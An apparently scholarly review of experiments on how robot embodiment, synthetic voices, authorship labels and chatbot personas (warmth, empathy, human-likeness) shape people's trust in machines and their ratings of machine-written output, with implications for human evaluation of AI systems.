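People can follow a robot they have seen fail even when there is no smoke. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, invited 40 people to a house, supposedly for lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so they dealt with the friend's robot. It worked properly for some visitors, but for others it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

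The robot then asked visitors to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, and it gave them the password to the friend's account. Visitors rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy than the working one, but they were about as willing to do what it asked.

A survey about this robot would therefore have suggested that people had adjusted their trust to its performance, although their behaviour suggested otherwise. But with about 20 people in each group, the experiment would reliably detect only a large difference in obedience, such as 90% against 50%, so it could have missed a moderate one.

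The visitors' explanations help show why they obeyed the robot. Salem and colleagues classed 26 of the 40 as on "autopilot", following instructions without questioning them. Six expressed regret, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and a few compared the situation with Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience to authority. Visitors could also reasonably assume that the owner had told the robot what to ask for. People in a laboratory also comply partly because they trust the laboratory, which has to keep its volunteers safe.

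The type of request did matter, because visitors' willingness to comply depended on whether they could undo the effects. They considered what might happen if the robot was wrong, even though they made little use of the evidence that it often was.

As with the guide robot, every participant met the same robot. The two experiments show that a robot can still influence people after they lose their good opinion of it, but neither compared the robot with a tablet giving the same instructions, so they can't show how much of the influence came from the robot's body.

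### What a voice changes

Haresamudram and colleagues varied body and voice separately. In their experiment, 785 people each watched one three-minute video of a travel assistant called Otto helping a customer plan a holiday. Otto was either a loudspeaker or a humanoid robot. It had one of four voices: a real person's, an AI-generated one, an older text-to-speech voice, or a human voice distorted to sound robotic. A separate group of 216 listeners had rated the real voice as the most lifelike, followed by the AI voice.

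Neither the body nor the voice significantly affected trust. Both affected how human-like Otto seemed, the voice apparently more than the body. Nearly 400 people saw each body, so the experiment would probably have detected a difference in trust as small as d = 0.2.

This result doesn't fit well with the medium effect in the pooled research. One possible reason is that viewers watched Otto succeed every time, which gave them better grounds for trust than its face or voice. Appearance may matter more when people have no other evidence. The researchers also collected the data for one version at a time over two weeks, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In addition, viewers only had to imagine relying on Otto.

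Tone of voice may affect trust more than how human the voice sounds. Haresamudram and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a "smiling voice" increased trust in an agent and sustained it despite evidence that the agent was untrustworthy. That experiment bears more directly on over-trust than the Otto study does, because it compared people's trust with how the agent acted.

In *Attractive synthetic voices*, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025) played 75 people the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" in four human and four synthetic voices, each with four emotional tones. Listeners rated happy-sounding voices above sad or angry ones, whether the speaker was human or synthetic. They often mistook synthetic voices for human ones, but found the synthetic voices less attractive on average.

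The listeners gave these ratings before the researchers asked them which voices were artificial, so open prejudice against AI is not the most likely explanation, though some listeners may have suspected that a voice was artificial. The researchers generated the synthetic voices in December 2022, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. The researchers asked about attractiveness and willingness to interact, which may not predict whether someone would take a voice's advice.

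Companies can now change a voice's manner with a short instruction. In *Do AI voices follow social nuances?*, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) had 22 voices from OpenAI and Google read the same 105-word passage, ten times politely and ten times casually. The polite readings were slower on both platforms, as polite human speech tends to be, and people could tell the two styles apart. Rabin and colleagues did not measure trust but cite research in which people rated polite-sounding agents as more trustworthy even when the words stayed the same.

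If that holds for current voices, a developer could make an answer seem more trustworthy without changing its wording. An evaluator who reads the transcript would be judging something different from what the user hears. Comparing ratings of the transcript with ratings of the recording would be an easy way to measure the effect.

### When looking more human lowers trust

Human-like features can also put people off. According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, people like robots more as they become more human-like, but feel uneasy when the robots look almost human. Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, pooled 131 evaluations of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. People generally responded better to more human-like robots. But few of the studies used very human-like ones, so the analysis could not show whether liking drops for those robots.

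Even a real drop in liking need not reduce reliance. *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) lists measures including familiarity, eeriness, avoidance and viewing time. People could still follow a robot to an exit even if it scored badly on all of these.

A machine's apparent feelings, as well as its looks, may make people uneasy. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), 193 students took part in a scripted session with an AI counsellor. It looked either machine-like or human-like, and it revealed nothing, a little or a lot about its own experiences and emotions. Students felt closest to the machine-like counsellor when it revealed a little, and their trust followed a similar pattern. Ratings of the human-like counsellor generally rose as it revealed more.

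A confession of deep emotion may have seemed out of place coming from something that looked like a machine. However, each version had only about 32 students, and the researchers had not predicted this pattern, so the study needs repeating.

Pinney, Carroll and Newbury (2022), in *Human-robot interaction*, report that adding a face to a robot made some people trust it less and others trust it more. They showed 74 people online pictures of a small robot called the Canbot without a face, and 37 said they would trust it. With a face added, 20 of those 37 said they would not trust it or were unsure, and about half of those who had first been unsure said they would trust it.

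These opposite shifts may have little to do with the face. Someone who first answered "yes" can only keep that answer or become less trusting, while someone who was unsure has room to become more trusting. If many respondents answered partly at random, both shifts would appear even if the researchers had shown the same picture twice. The researchers could have measured how much of the change was noise by showing a control group the original picture again.

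The paper is also unclear about which face produced the result. The text refers to a version with realistic human eyes, while a caption describes a smiling cartoon face. This matters because 80% of participants disliked the realistic eyes, but the researchers conclude that cartoon faces encouraged trust.

In another part of the survey, people saw several Canbots, each displaying a different answer to 997 × 1,066, and had to pick the one they trusted to be right. Sixty-four per cent chose the robot with the fewest visual changes, and its answer was wrong. Pinney and colleagues attribute the choice to appearance. But each robot displayed only one answer, so people may have chosen that robot because its number looked plausible. Swapping the answers between the robots would separate these explanations.

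### Calm robots, cute robots and the job they do

The best look for a robot seems to depend on its job. In *Calm beats cute* (Buchem, Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues, 2026), 126 people watched a video of someone doing a breathing exercise with Neffy, a small tabletop robot whose upper body moves in time with the breathing. They then judged pictures of four designs: a cartoon-like humanoid, a meditative humanoid, an animal and a machine.

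People rated the animal-like robot warmest and the machine-like robot lowest on every measure. They rated the meditative humanoid highest for competence, trustworthiness and suitability as a breathing companion, ahead of the cartoon-like humanoid, even though they found the two about equally human-like. Neither warmth nor human-likeness alone explains which robot people trusted most.

Buchem and colleagues attribute this to the fit between a robot's look and its function. They cite an experiment in which people preferred robots whose human-likeness matched how sociable the task was, and cooperated more when a robot's behaviour matched the task's seriousness. Their own study had only one task, so it can't show that people would prefer a cute robot for a different one. Participants did not do the exercise with any of the designs, so their answers reflect only their expectations.

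Together with the pooled results, this suggests that human-like features raise trust most reliably when the task is social and the features suit it. A gentle face and a slow voice, for example, are part of what a breathing companion offers. When a machine only has to be accurate, people have less reason to care about these features, and visible success may outweigh them, as it perhaps did for Otto. Features that clash with the task or with one another can lower trust.

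Whether higher trust becomes over-trust also depends on how easily people can check the machine and undo its mistakes. The people in the smoke did not know where the robot's route led, although they knew the way they had come in. The people in the house were more careful about requests they could not reverse. The risk is therefore probably greatest when a machine looks and sounds right for a job its users can't check. A calm voice suits a medical assistant and may comfort a patient, but the patient can't judge from it whether the dose is correct.

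## How does the stated identity of a system change the verdict on the same output?

Someone reading medical advice on a screen can't see or hear its author, but usually knows whether it came from a doctor or a machine. Researchers test the effect of this knowledge with label experiments. They show everyone the same text, randomly vary what they tell each person about its author, and compare the ratings.

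Showing people the same output under different labels isolates the effect of identity much better than comparing robots or chatbots does, because only one line changes. However, a label can convey more than whether the source is a human or a machine. "Doctor" also implies credentials, so a gap between judgments of "doctor" and "AI" output may reflect respect for doctors more than distrust of machines. Some people also overlook the label or don't believe it. Researchers often exclude those who can't recall it, which can leave groups that are no longer strictly comparable.

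### Replies to people in distress

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received a reply written by a language model. The researchers attributed the reply to either a human or an AI. Participants rated the replies attributed to a human as more empathic and supportive, and these replies left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

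The responder's stated identity had a moderate effect on rated empathy. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, reports a difference of d = 0.34 in the original study and d = 0.47 in the replication, which tested 272 people with a different language model. Both groups in the replication rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average, so people who thought a machine was answering still found the replies empathic.

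The replies in this experiment were not quite identical, because the model wrote a new one for each person. People also knew who would supposedly answer before they described their experience. Someone expecting a human reader may write more openly and give the model more detail, so better replies could explain some of the gap. Outsiders could check this by rating the replies without seeing the labels.

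A lower empathy rating is not necessarily a mistake either. Empathy includes understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling and caring about the person. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised sharing and care. In Zhao's replication, the gap was significant for those two aspects but not for understanding (p = .078). A reader can see from the text whether a reply shows understanding. But anyone who thinks that a program feels nothing has a reason to discount "I feel for you" when it comes from one. For that reader, the label is evidence about whether the writer shares the feeling or cares, though not about how well the reply is worded.

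### The same medical advice from a doctor and an AI

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) had participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked about a topic such as giving up smoking or having a colonoscopy and received an answer. The same answers were attributed to a doctor, to an AI, or to a doctor working with an AI. The researchers tested 1,050 people from about 60 countries, then a representative UK sample of 1,230.

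| What people judged | Advantage of the "doctor" label over the "AI" label |
|---|---|
| Empathy | d = 0.27 in the first study, at least 0.21 in the second |
| Reliability | d = 0.28 in the first study, at least 0.21 in the second |
| Ease of understanding | No significant difference in either study |
| Willingness to follow the advice | d of at least 0.31 (second study only) |
| Saving a link to the service | 19.3% against 18.5%, not significant (second study only) |

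With d = 0.28, about 61% of the people who saw the doctor label would rate the advice above the average rating from those who saw the AI label, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

The "doctor and AI" label lowered ratings of empathy and reliability about as much as "AI" alone. Yet this label was accurate, because ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited and checked them. People given accurate information therefore thought less of the advice than people the researchers had misled.

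The result for ease of understanding counts against a general halo effect, which would have lowered every score. Readers can tell whether a paragraph is clear, but most can't tell whether its medical content is right, so they have more reason to rely on the author's identity when judging the content. Relying on identity may be sensible for a patient, but not for an evaluator who is supposed to measure the AI's reliability.

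People said they were reluctant to follow the AI's advice, but they showed no such reluctance to save the link. However, saving it took little effort and may have reflected only curiosity.

Mentioning AI can also lower people's opinions of a person who uses it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent if the description mentioned AI, even when the doctor used it only for administration (3.71 against 3.85 points). Concern about wrong diagnoses can't easily explain this drop, because using software for paperwork is little indication of a doctor's medical skill. However, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) describes mixed results for doctors who use AI support. Some studies found that people trusted them as much as doctors working alone.

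Other factors can easily outweigh label effects of this size. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found advice more credible when it supposedly came from a licensed nurse than from either of two AI sources. But whether the advice matched their expectations mattered more, especially when the risk was high. An evaluator without medical training may therefore mark down correct but surprising advice, regardless of who supposedly wrote it.

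### When the text matters more than the label

Researchers have to vary both the label and the text to compare their effects. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used 50 pieces of advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, all addressed to a friend facing a break-up. They randomly assigned 931 participants to be told that humans had written the advice, that an AI had written it, or nothing about its author. Each person rated five texts, and the analysis included 641 participants. The table gives the average ratings for quality, out of 5.

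| Actual author | Labelled "human" | No label | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

People preferred GPT-4's advice under every label (d = 0.41 overall). The label had no significant effect at the researchers' strict threshold of .01 (p = .038). A second experiment with 500 people found small effects on quality (d = 0.26) and emotional empathy (d = 0.21).

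These results fit the medical experiments better than the word "no" suggests. For GPT-4's texts, the difference in ratings between the "human" and "AI" labels in the first experiment works out at about d = 0.23, close to what Reis and colleagues found. Ratings without a label were also nearly as high as those with the human label, which suggests that the AI label lowers ratings more than the human label raises them.

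Labels could also distort comparisons between people and machines. GPT-4 led by 0.48 points without labels and by 0.27 with truthful ones. If the difference is real, a company that let evaluators see who wrote each answer would underestimate its model's advantage by nearly half.

The groups were less comparable than random assignment implies, because Festor and colleagues removed 288 people who could not recall their instructions. This left 268 people with the AI label, 218 with the human label and 155 with no label. They had also chosen the most human-sounding texts, which made both labels believable. A "human" label on obviously mechanical prose might have little effect.

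Disclosure appears to shift ratings by a similar amount in research on stories. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* (2024) measured how much people empathised with stories by humans and by ChatGPT. When authorship was hidden, people felt slightly more empathy for human stories than for ready-made ChatGPT ones (d = 0.24), and disclosure widened the gap to 0.60. When ChatGPT instead based its story on the reader's own, people felt more empathy for ChatGPT's story if authorship was hidden (d = 0.47), but disclosure reduced this gap to about 0.12, which was not significant. Disclosure therefore shifted empathy towards the human stories by roughly 0.35 in both comparisons, but they drew more empathy than ChatGPT's only when its stories were ready-made.

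The same two effects can cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when both were accurately labeled. However, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) reports that people given a choice tend to pick a human, even though they rate the AI's empathy higher.

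### Research summaries and changing attitudes

Disclosure sometimes favours the AI. In Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), *LLM or Human?*, 69 people with a background in machine learning or a related subject read abstracts of research papers. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, one edited by a language model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Half the readers were told which version they were reading. The others had to guess, and did no better than chance.

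Readers who knew who had written each abstract gave higher ratings than those who guessed. On a scale from −2 to 2, estimated trust in the edited abstracts was 0.83 among informed readers and 0.28 among those who guessed. For the original abstracts, it was 0.78 and 0.38, while for the fully machine-written ones the two groups hardly differed (0.54 and 0.51). When readers then saw all three versions, the informed group chose the edited abstract 55% of the time, while the guessing group had no significant preference.

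Perhaps these readers, all of whom had used language models, thought a human draft edited by a machine combined the strengths of both. But every label was true, so the experiment didn't isolate the label's effect. Nobody saw an original abstract described as "edited by AI", and the preference could depend on real features of the edited text that readers noticed once they knew what to look for. Trying to spot AI involvement may also have made the guessing group more critical. The published tests of the ratings show whether each average differs from zero, but not whether the two groups differ from each other.

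Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of d = −0.21. Aversion was strongest towards robots. It has declined over time, and in the most recent studies it was close to zero for judgments of performance and competence, though people's feelings and behaviour still showed some aversion. Similarly, in the experiments above, the label affected empathy and willingness to follow advice more than clarity.

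In their data, aversion averaged −0.27 when the alternative was a human expert and practically zero when it was an ordinary person. Much of what looks like a preference for humans may therefore be a preference for experts. However, many of the pooled studies did not hold the output constant, so the averages don't measure the effect of a label alone.

### A toddler that books flights

A label can also describe what kind of AI a system is. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had people plan a holiday by text chat with what they thought was a bot. Customer-support workers actually wrote the replies, and they did not know how the researchers had described the bot to each participant.

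Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", both of which suggest competence. Others read that it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager". A fifth group read no description. Before the chat, participants rated how usable they expected the bot to be. Afterwards, they rated how usable it was and said whether they would keep using it. All three averages in the table are out of 5.

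| Competence suggested | Usability expected | Usability after the chat | Willingness to keep using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.41 | 4.02 | 4.25 |
| High | 3.10 | 3.58 | 3.42 |

People expected less of the toddler and the teenager, but rated them higher afterwards (about d = 0.5 for usability and 0.7 for continued use). Psychologists have two theories of how expectations affect ratings. According to assimilation theory, people perceive what they expect, so high expectations raise the rating. According to contrast theory, people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of expectations, so high expectations lower the rating.

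These results support a contrast effect. One description produced expectations 0.69 points higher than the other but final ratings 0.44 points lower, so each extra point of expectation lowered the rating by about 0.6 points. Both groups were pleasantly surprised because a person was doing the bot's work, but those who had expected a bot like a toddler were more surprised. The result agrees with the experiment on angry customers, where a warning that the chatbot was "just a bot" reduced the penalty for its human-like design.

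Khadpe and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that people will view an agent negatively if it projects high competence, however competent it is. The "professional" bots still scored above the middle of the scale and did better than people had expected. The experiment also had only 140 participants across five groups and tested one level of performance. Some people may have rated the "toddler" bot by a toddler's standards, which would be leniency rather than a better opinion of its work. But leniency doesn't so easily explain why they wanted to use the bot again.

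The results for warmth were less clear. Descriptions that suggested warmth raised expected warmth from 2.71 to 3.53, but the ratings after the chat were 3.50 and 3.64, too close to distinguish. People still said they were more willing to cooperate with the bots described as warm. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this willingness to assimilation, though the similar warmth ratings suggest that the conversation largely replaced people's first impressions.

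In another study, people were more interested in trying a bot when its description suggested competence and warmth. Developers therefore have a reason to advertise competence even if doing so later lowers the bot's ratings. People who rate a heavily promoted system may also start with higher expectations than those who rate an obscure one, which makes the two systems' scores hard to compare.

### Caring, manipulative or without motives

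Descriptions of a system's motives seem to work the other way. Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk with a mental health support chatbot for about half an hour, according to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* They randomly told each participant that the chatbot cared about their well-being, would try to deceive them, or had no motives. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

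Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% came to believe it. Among those given a neutral description, 79% believed their description, but only 44% of those told that the chatbot was manipulative did. The "caring" group also rated the chatbot's mental health advice as more effective than the other groups did. The favourable description raised the rating, which is an assimilation effect.

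The abstract of *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (MIT Media Lab) also reports that people who perceived a caring motive in the chatbot found it more trustworthy and empathic. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the randomly assigned groups, because someone who enjoyed the conversation for other reasons might both trust the chatbot and decide that it cared.

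People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote more positively, it responded more positively in turn, and the difference grew as the conversation went on. The description therefore changed the output as well as people's judgment of it. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the finished transcripts to new evaluators who knew nothing about the descriptions. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, and current models adapt to their users much better than GPT-3 did, so this feedback loop may be stronger today.

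This result may differ from that of the toddler experiment because people had less they could check. The holiday planners could see whether the bot found a flight and a suitable hotel, so they had clear evidence to compare with their expectations. Nobody can see a motive, and it is hard to tell after half an hour whether advice about mental health was good. People may rely on the description when the evidence is ambiguous. None of these experiments varied both the description and how easily people could check the work, so this remains a guess. If it is right, a flattering description would do the most harm where evaluators are least able to find mistakes.

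### Partners labelled male or female

Some labels give a machine a social identity that has no bearing on what it can do. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) tested gender labels with 402 people in the UK, who played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if neither does. A player who refuses while the other cooperates gets 100.

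Participants met a new partner in every round and were told only whether it was a human or a bot and which gender it identified with. A computer actually picked every partner's move at random, so the partners' behaviour could not explain any difference in cooperation between the labels. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Partner's gender label | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
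| Female | 55.0% | 62.2% |
| Male | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| Non-binary | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| No gender | 48.5% | 49.0% |

The gap between female and male AI partners was almost 15 percentage points. Calling the partner an AI instead of a human made only about a 3-point difference overall (49% against 52%), which was not significant.

People's reasons for refusing to cooperate also varied with the partner's gender and whether the partner was human or AI. Participants predicted each partner's move, so the researchers could distinguish distrust from exploitation. Among those who refused to cooperate with a female partner, human or AI, 49% expected her to cooperate and took advantage of it. Only 18% did so with male partners, and most people refused because they expected the partner to refuse too. Exploitation accounted for 41% of refusals with AI partners and 30% with human partners.

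Bazazi and colleagues suggest that giving an AI a gender makes people more cooperative, because earlier studies with genderless machines found less cooperation with AI than with humans. Their figures don't support this well, since the AI with no gender got 48.5% cooperation, more than the male one and slightly more than the non-binary one. Every participant also saw all eight labels in quick succession, which may have made gender more prominent than it would be in ordinary use.

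Other experiments suggest that the penalty for an "AI" label in such games depends on the players and on how the machine behaves. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 people each in Japan and the United States. Japanese participants cooperated with AI as much as with humans, while Americans cooperated with it less. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people knew that their partners were machines and exchanged messages with them before each choice. They cooperated with fair agents as much as with humans, but less with selfish agents and with agents designed to be cooperative. By contrast, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) found that an AI partner led people to make choices that reduced payoffs in all five games.

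When people choose a partner before it has done anything, their choice shows what they expect of it, not how they judge its work. To test that judgment, researchers could attribute the same financial advice to an assistant called Emma or one called Mark. Which assistant scored higher might depend on what people were asked to rate. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found female-voiced agents friendlier but less intelligent, so Emma could score higher for helpfulness and lower for accuracy.

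### The name of the model

None of these experiments varied the name of a model, so they offer only indirect evidence about evaluators who know which company's system they are rating. A famous name raises expectations of competence. The toddler experiment suggests that those expectations could lower the rating when the evaluator can check the answer, because an ordinary mistake would be more disappointing. But if the evaluator can't check it, the experiment on motives suggests that a trusted name could raise the rating.

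A direct test would show human evaluators the same good and faulty answers with the correct system's name, another system's name or no name. Studies of automated judges that see model names can't replace this test, because language models and people may respond differently to a name. The test would need faulty answers because a famous name would do the most harm if it raised only their scores.

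## Does a warm or human-like chatbot persona earn better ratings?

A developer can give a text-only chatbot a persona through its wording. The chatbot can show warmth (friendliness and apparent goodwill) with greetings, praise and emojis. It can show cognitive empathy by working out what the user thinks or feels, and affective empathy by seeming to share the feeling. It can also talk about its own feelings, make jokes, or adopt a chatty style with many follow-up questions. These features often occur together and are hard to separate (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, *HumT DumT*, 2025), so researchers often treat them as a single quality called human-likeness.

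Some researchers write one answer and reword it in a different tone, keeping the substance fixed. Many others have a model write the answers under different instructions, but a model told to be cold may also leave out a useful suggestion and be rated lower for that reason.

### Warmth and competence in 2,000 exchanges

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They had 115 people, with an average age of 21, talk to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for 58 participants, and its affective and cognitive empathy for the other 57. Each trait had three levels, so each participant met nine combinations and rated each one after two exchanges.

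The table shows how much the ratings changed, on seven-point scales, when a trait went from its lowest level to its highest.

| Rating | Warmth | Competence | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | Not significant | +0.49 | +0.37 |
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 | Not significant | +0.50 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 | Not significant | +0.87 |
| Closeness | +0.76 | +0.41 | +0.27 | +0.24 |

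Warmth improved all four ratings and made the exchanges less frustrating. Competence mattered about four times as much as warmth for trust and nearly six times as much for usefulness, but it did not make the chatbot seem more human. People found a chatbot more useful if it seemed to understand them, but not if it only seemed to share their feelings.

Most of the benefit of warmth came from raising it from the lowest level to the middle one, so people seem to have penalised coldness more than they rewarded extra friendliness. That increase added 0.67 points to usefulness ratings, while raising competence from the middle level to the highest added only 0.45. Warmth could not make up for incompetence, but these figures suggest it could decide a comparison between two good chatbots.

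These results do not show that warmth biased people's judgment. The model's instructions listed trustworthiness and sincerity as parts of warmth, so telling it to show little warmth partly meant telling it to seem untrustworthy. People who then trusted it less were responding sensibly. The model also wrote a new answer each time, so the warm and cold answers may have differed in content.

Each participant discussed one topic: biology, nineteenth-century American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationship advice. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed lifestyle or relationships found the chatbot more human-like (4.09 against 3.32) and felt closer to it (2.51 against 1.68) than people who discussed biology or history. The topic made no significant difference to trust or usefulness.

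Kadambi and colleagues' analysis mainly shows that some ratings were higher on average when the topic was personal, although they write that personal topics "amplified" the effects of the traits. One likely reason for the higher ratings is that a conversation about a relationship gives a chatbot more chances to show that it understands the user. People rated the chatbot much better at taking their perspective on personal topics than on other topics (3.68 against 2.64).

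A disagreeable persona can also make a chatbot seem less intelligent. In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), Becker, Ahrens and colleagues had 66 people read one of two transcripts in which a chatbot correctly guessed a word someone had in mind. In one, the chatbot was polite, and in the other it made snide remarks and showed little interest in the game. Readers rated the polite chatbot as more intelligent (about d = 0.5) and more desirable as a teammate. Wanting a pleasant teammate is reasonable. The higher intelligence rating looks more like a halo effect, although the polite chatbot may also have asked better questions.

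### The same answer in a warmer tone

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) compared warm and neutral versions of the same answers. A model wrote neutral answers to six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. It then reworded each answer to begin with "Amazing question!", include emojis and end with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The 199 people in the final sample saw either the warm or the neutral answers, and half of the answers in each version were wrong. Participants could check the answers online before choosing one of four options.

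People agreed with wrong answers more often when the tone was warm (p = .030). Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement, so someone who would have accepted a wrong answer in a neutral tone half the time would accept it in a warm tone about two thirds of the time. The true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1-fold to 3.9-fold.

Warmth seemed to increase agreement with correct answers by almost as much as with wrong ones, though this result narrowly missed significance (p = .057). In signal detection terms, that looks more like a lower threshold for accepting answers than a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It might also explain why warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. The chatbot was right half the time, so accepting more of its answers could help about as often as it hurt. But the evidence is thin, since the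 effect on agreement was not significant when Yazan and colleagues analysed right and wrong answers together (p = .077).

The same three researchers found a different effect when a chatbot argued for an opinion. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), they asked 407 people in the UK to judge a fictional city's budget for the risks of a flood barrier. Participants read that experts recommended the budget, then talked to a chatbot that used the same counterarguments with everyone. Its tone was either warm or neutral. With some participants, it also related its explanations to their work or hobbies.

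Without this tailoring, the warm chatbot was less persuasive than the neutral one, lowering people's confidence in the experts by about 7 fewer points on a 100-point scale (p = .031). Tailoring without warmth reduced persuasiveness by about as much, but a chatbot that used both was roughly as persuasive as one that used neither. Warmth did not significantly change people's trust in the chatbot or their final decision about the budget.

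Praise and emojis may have seemed out of place in a discussion of flood risk, or made people suspect that the chatbot was trying to win them over. The warm answers were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for length and readability.

Both experiments compared a friendly chatbot with an even friendlier one. People rated the warmth of the neutral versions at 4.78 and 4.49 out of 7 on average, probably because current models are friendly by default. Kadambi and colleagues found little benefit from warmth above the middle level, so these experiments may have missed the larger penalty for a cold chatbot.

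### Human-likeness in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested whether a human-like persona has the same effect in different parts of the world. They first had 1,100 people spend about four minutes chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language on everyday topics such as food. Two hundred were from the United States, and 100 each were from Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil.

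When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, about 32% of people mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view and 22% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth or consciousness. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the comments, and even the human coders often disagreed about how to classify them.

A second study used such cues to make the chatbot more or less human-like for 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two sets of features:

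- **Design:** The human-like version had a human name and icon, an informal tone, emojis, and replies that varied in length and speed. The machine-like version had a robot icon and replied in a fast, neutral and consistent way.
- **Sociability:** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

Across all six countries, people rated the chatbot with both sets of human-like features 0.39 points higher for human-likeness, on a five-point scale, than the one with neither. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe this increase as reliable across all the countries they sampled, but in separate analyses of each country it was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

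The more human-like chatbot did not earn more trust overall. To measure trust, the researchers gave each person 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the chatbot. The chatbot received three times that amount and decided how much to return. People sent almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002), and the study was large enough to rule out an average effect as small as d = 0.2. People wrote more to the human-like chatbot (d = 0.25), perhaps partly because it wrote more to them.

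In some countries, the effects went in opposite directions. Brazilians who used the more human-like versions reported more trust, were more eager to use the chatbot again and were more likely to see it as a friend. Japanese participants scored lower on all three measures when the chatbot had the human-like design but not the sociable conversation. Perhaps the name and emojis seemed insincere without friendly conversation.

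These national differences are tentative. The researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three human-like versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, and chance alone would produce about five significant results. Each version had only about 100 people per country. If the differences are real, a persona's ratings could depend on where the developer recruits evaluators.

People saw the human-like versions of the chatbot as more human but trusted them no more, which is stronger evidence against the assumption that human-likeness always raises trust. This may be because those versions did not seem more competent or intelligent. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, greater warmth raised both perceived competence and trust, so a persona may increase trust mainly when it also makes the chatbot seem more capable. But sending points to a chatbot tests whether people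 expect it to share money, which may differ from whether they believe its answers. The conversations were also about everyday subjects, so the result may not apply to medical or financial advice.

### Eight ways of asking for a donation

People's opinion of a chatbot can also change without a matching change in what they do. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the EU and the UK chat for three minutes with Alex, a chatbot that asked them to support a fictional wildlife charity. Alex had one of eight personalities, each a combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Participants then received a virtual €10 and decided how much to donate.

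People found the pessimistic versions less trustworthy and less competent than the optimistic ones, and the rational versions more competent than the emotional ones. But the amount they gave did not differ significantly between the eight personalities (p = .07), and if anything, they gave slightly more to the pessimistic versions (p = .05).

Across the whole sample, people who thought better of Alex gave more. Each additional point of trust was associated with €0.97 more in donations, and each additional point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. If those opinions had caused the donations, the pessimistic versions should have raised about €0.55 less per person than the optimistic ones. Genç and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic appeals put people in a bad mood, which they relieved by giving. The donations could also have influenced the opinions, because people rated Alex after donating,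 and those who had given more had a reason to judge Alex trustworthy.

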